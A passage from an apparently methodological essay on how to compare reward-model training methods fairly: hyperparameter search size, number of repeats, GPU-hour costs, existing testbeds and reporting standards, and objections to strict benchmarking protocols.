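| 20 configurations, 3 searches, ID validation | 240 | 2,880 | 88% |
| 10 configurations, 5 searches, ID validation | 200 | 2,400 | 65% |
| 5 configurations, 5 searches, ID validation | 100 | 1,200 | 41% |
| 10 configurations, 1 search, 2 reruns | 48 | 576 | 65% |
| 5 configurations, 1 search, 2 reruns | 28 | 336 | 41% |

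A smaller search hurts a method more when the method is more sensitive to its settings. ID accuracy ranged from 80.0% to 81.4% across the six configurations of an ordinary reward model that Lin and colleagues list, and from 78.1% to 80.5% across twelve configurations of DPO. A small search is therefore unlikely to lower the ordinary reward model's ID accuracy much, but it could put a more sensitive method at a disadvantage. OOD accuracy can vary more. For example, changing the weight on GRM's text loss lowered its OOD accuracy by eight points.

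Cutting the number of repeats can weaken a comparison more than shrinking the search. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.8 points, as assumed earlier, the 95% interval from three repeats extends 2.8 points either side of the average, even with unlimited test pairs. That is too wide to confirm a two-point gain. With five repeats, it extends 1.4 points. Ten configurations and five searches therefore suit many claims better than 20 configurations and three searches, and they take 480 fewer hours. Pooling the variation of all four methods would narrow the intervals, but only if the methods are about equally stable. The robust training that Mandal and colleagues tested was far less stable at one setting than at the others.

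Searching once and retraining only the chosen configuration requires the least compute. Yu and colleagues used one search of ten trials and two reruns for their image classifiers, which took 12 models per setting instead of DomainBed's 60. Runs from one search share any luck in that search, so their results are correlated, as several judgements on one prompt are. If the correlation is 0.3, three runs from one search are as informative as 1.9 independent searches, and unlimited reruns would be as informative as 3.3.

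*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* compared repeating the full hyperparameter search with searching once and rerunning only the training, on five tasks. On one task, 100 full searches took 1,070 hours, while a single search with 100 reruns took 21 hours. When the reruns changed only the initial weights, the resulting performance estimate was at most about as precise as one from two full searches. Also changing the data split, data order and other random choices made the estimate as precise as one from two to 100 full searches, depending on the task, and took no extra computing time. A researcher who has time for only one search should therefore vary all the other random choices in the reruns.

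Tuning on smaller models saves more compute. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) used results from small models to narrow the search for larger ones, and still trained 2,900 models in about 30,000 GPU-hours. But Wen, Hall and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse late in training, when the learning rate falls. Short tuning runs should therefore complete their own learning-rate schedule, and researchers should recheck a few settings at full size.

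### Existing testbeds and reporting standards

No testbed discussed here covers the whole protocol. DomainBed automates the searches, selection rules and repeats, but for image classifiers. AlgoPerf has stricter tuning rules, but measures how quickly an algorithm reaches a target on data like its training data. *ControlledShifts* makes it easy to define new shifts, but has no preference pairs or policies. Clymer and colleagues' GENIES is closest in subject, but its selection of shifts puts ordinary fine-tuning at a disadvantage. A testbed for reward models could combine AlgoPerf's tuning rules with shifts made by re-splitting preference data, and add stored answers for best-of-n tests.

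Reporting standards help readers check a comparison but do not make it fair. *EvalCards* (2025) recommends standard names and version numbers for benchmarks, and warns that reporting must remain manageable. It proposes testing short and long versions to see whether readers can find an evaluation's conditions and recognize unsupported claims. The *Evaluation Cards* (2026) framework links each score to a record of the run and a description of the benchmark, and provides a tool for monitoring how completely developers report their evaluations.

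*Evaluation Cards* deliberately imposes no checklist, so a researcher could use it to document a comparison in which the new method had 20 trials and the baseline had one. For reward models, a useful card would also list the source of the prompts, answers and labels, the selection rule, the number of trials and GPU-hours for each method, and the number of times the researcher used the test set.

### Objections to a strict protocol

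The full design takes 2,880 GPU-hours, which is a lot for one claim, but only the broadest claims need it. A researcher without that much compute can make a narrower claim, and the exploratory version takes 168 GPU-hours. Even the full design uses only about a tenth of the compute in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. Scoring the first AlgoPerf competition took about 49,240 hours on machines with eight GPUs each, or roughly 394,000 GPU-hours.

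Such rules favour rich laboratories if reviewers demand the full version for every paper. But loose rules also favour them, because they can try hundreds of configurations and report only the best. Sharing results would help smaller groups more than lowering the standard would. If someone publishes the tuned baseline and rival methods with their item-by-item results, a newcomer only has to train the new method, which takes 60 models and 720 hours in the main design.

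A newcomer would first have to reproduce one or two of the published baselines, because small differences in software can affect results. In the 2026 AlgoPerf results, two versions of the winning algorithm, written in different programming frameworks, reached the target on different sets of tasks. No protocol can remove the disadvantage small groups have in showing that a gain holds in larger models.

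People will learn to game any fixed protocol. AlgoPerf's organizers anticipated this and tested entries on modified versions of some tasks. An entry that failed on the modified version lost its score for the original. On a task that involved predicting molecular properties, five of the eleven entries in the main track lost their scores this way, including the organizers' own baseline. A reward-model benchmark could do the same with a private test source that is replaced regularly. Testing on a new source would also reveal search ranges that researchers had gradually fitted to the old one, a problem that no written rule can detect.

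Even when nobody games it, a fixed scoring rule favours some methods. In the 2026 AlgoPerf results, the optimizer Muon rose from sixth place to first when the organizers made the targets 12% easier. This is another reason to publish results for each distribution shift instead of relying on one combined score.

A team choosing a reward model for its chatbot should trust a careful trial with that chatbot over any benchmark. But a trial measures the combined effect of the reward model, policy, prompts and training algorithm. A team that ran only such a trial might reject a good training method because its reward model was a poor match for the policy. Some reward models were poorly matched in this way in the PPO runs of Malik and colleagues.

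Results from one system may also fail to carry over to another. The two optimizer benchmarks described above were careful, yet Muon beat Mars in one and lost to it in the other. Wen, Hall and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to batch size. Deployed systems differ in many more ways, so a successful deployment shows that a method can work but gives other teams little guidance on whether it will work for them.
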